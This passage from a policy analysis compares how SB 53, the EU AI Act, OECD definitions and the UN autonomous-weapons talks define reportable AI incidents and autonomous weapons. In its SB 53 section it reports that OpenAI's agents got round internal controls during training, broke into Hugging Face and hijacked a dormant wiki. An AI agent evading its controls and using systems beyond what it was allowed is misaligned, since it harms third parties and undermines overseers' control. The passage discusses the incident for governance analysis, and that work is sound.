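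Both laws limit which developers the definition affects. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Few companies therefore had a reason to contest the definition, though those few could afford expert legal help.

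### Rules that wait for someone to get hurt

Under SB 53, as National Law Review summarises it, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose most capable model is stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft until someone has been hurt or killed, and by then the authorities have lost their best chance to prevent the harm. The developer can't see what the thieves do with the model, because it runs on their computers.

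Gomez and colleagues made this criticism in a study of the rules as they stood in April 2026. They argue that a duty to report should start before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: the authorities have little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely if they do nothing, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The World Health Organization already takes this approach with smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case.

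The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined a serious incident as one that led to death or serious damage, or that "might have led or might lead" to them. The version that Parliament adopted in 2024 covers only events that lead to harm. The Code of Practice partly makes up for this by requiring companies that sign it to report serious security breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days.

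Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases. They found that five warranted international coordination, put two on a lower level of alert and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The test is modest because the same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. It does show that a rule can cover some dangers before they do harm without covering everything, since only three kinds of event qualify before harm occurs: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.

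Gomez and colleagues also criticise how these definitions handle harms that build up. At its peak, the image generator of xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. SB 53 covers only single incidents, and no single image comes near its threshold of 50 serious injuries. The EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" could cover such cases, but it gives developers nothing to measure. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for banks, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

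In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got round internal controls during training and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an unprecedented cyber incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law covers loss of control only when someone dies or is injured, which does not seem to have happened here. Under the OECD's definitions, however, the break-in was at least a hazard. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) links to an entry in the OECD's monitor for incidents of this kind.

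The vetoed SB 1047 might have covered it. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or when someone stole its weights, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says California should have kept the earlier one.

In August, OpenAI also proposed amending SB 53 to require monitoring for "serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI as defining these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means that conduct would count even if it hadn't yet caused harm, but the reference to confidential information narrows the definition. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a dormant German wiki. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly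 disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed this, partly because it didn't consider it a security incident. A dormant wiki may hold no confidential information, so OpenAI's proposed definition might not cover the hijacking either.

Participants in the OECD's workshops thought that mandatory reporting could make companies less willing to volunteer near misses, which is one argument for waiting. Another is that an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. These are reasons to keep the list of early triggers short, but the list should still include theft of model weights, which will probably be rare and which the developer is in the best position to notice.

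### Autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began informally in 2014, are governments' longest-running attempt to agree on a definition. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

For years, states proposed definitions of autonomous weapons that suited their own arsenals. A 2012 US military directive included any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Britain reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no machine could do at the time. In 2018, China proposed a definition that required several features at once, including that nobody could stop the weapon after launch. Few commanders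 want a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban based on that definition would have restricted armies very little.

The negotiators eventually settled on describing what the weapon does. The chair's working text of 2024 described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without a human user intervening. This wording is close to the American one and drops the requirement of human-like understanding. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines the term in much the same way. It adds that such a weapon need not use AI, and that many military drones don't qualify because a person still chooses the target.

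Some systems are still hard to classify. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) mentions Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli military reportedly used to help identify targets in Gaza. A human still approved the strikes, so the systems don't necessarily count as autonomous weapons. But an operator who approves whatever the software suggests has very little control, and a definition based on whether a human intervenes can't easily distinguish careful review from quick approval.

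On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The report set out elements for a future agreement and left open whether that agreement would be legally binding. Consensus was real progress for a body in which Russia, the United States and Israel each have a veto. Leaving the legal status open surely helped, because a state can more easily accept a definition it dislikes while that definition carries no obligations.

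The question came up again at the review conference in Geneva that November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. On the last night, negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning.

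Governments agreed to two more years of work on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

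### Decision rules, deadlines and fallbacks

| Case | Who decides | Deadline | Stakes | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Member governments, normally by consensus | None in law | Low, since nobody has to act on them | Each country keeps its own terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Expert chairs write it, the EU approves it | May 2025, missed by ten weeks | Legal duties for the largest developers | The Commission can write the rules |
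| Seoul commitments | Each company for itself | February 2025 | Reputation | Nothing changes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A majority vote and the governor's signature | The end of the legislative session | Fines and reporting duties | No state law |
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 states | End of 2026, extended by two years | Military advantage | Nothing changes, or willing states write a separate treaty |

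The consensus rule can't fully explain the trouble in Geneva, because the OECD also works by consensus and finished in under two years. But the OECD's definitions required no government to give anything up. The weapons talks also suggest that agreement is harder when it binds governments, since the experts agreed on elements in September but their governments could not agree in November to make them binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of its directors accusing some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. They could do that because the rule gives a veto to the states that benefit most from delay.

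The consequences of failing to agree probably matter as much. If a company held up the EU's Code because it disliked the draft, the Commission might write the rules instead, and the duties in the Act were due to apply from August 2025 either way. Meta refused to sign the Code but was still bound by the Act. By contrast, a state that blocks a weapons treaty keeps its weapons and faces no rules. This difference explains why the EU missed its deadline by only ten weeks, while the negotiators in Geneva gave themselves two more years.

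States that want a weapons treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention. Willing governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs a decade later, when consensus failed, while remaining in the Convention. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare to do this again. A group of willing states could agree on a strict definition quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine and cluster bomb treaties, and they would again be the hardest to persuade.

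The five cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. But the American laws show that disagreement over a definition can continue after legislators vote on it. Within a year of SB 53's signing, both its author and one of the largest companies it regulates were asking to change the definition of what a developer must report.
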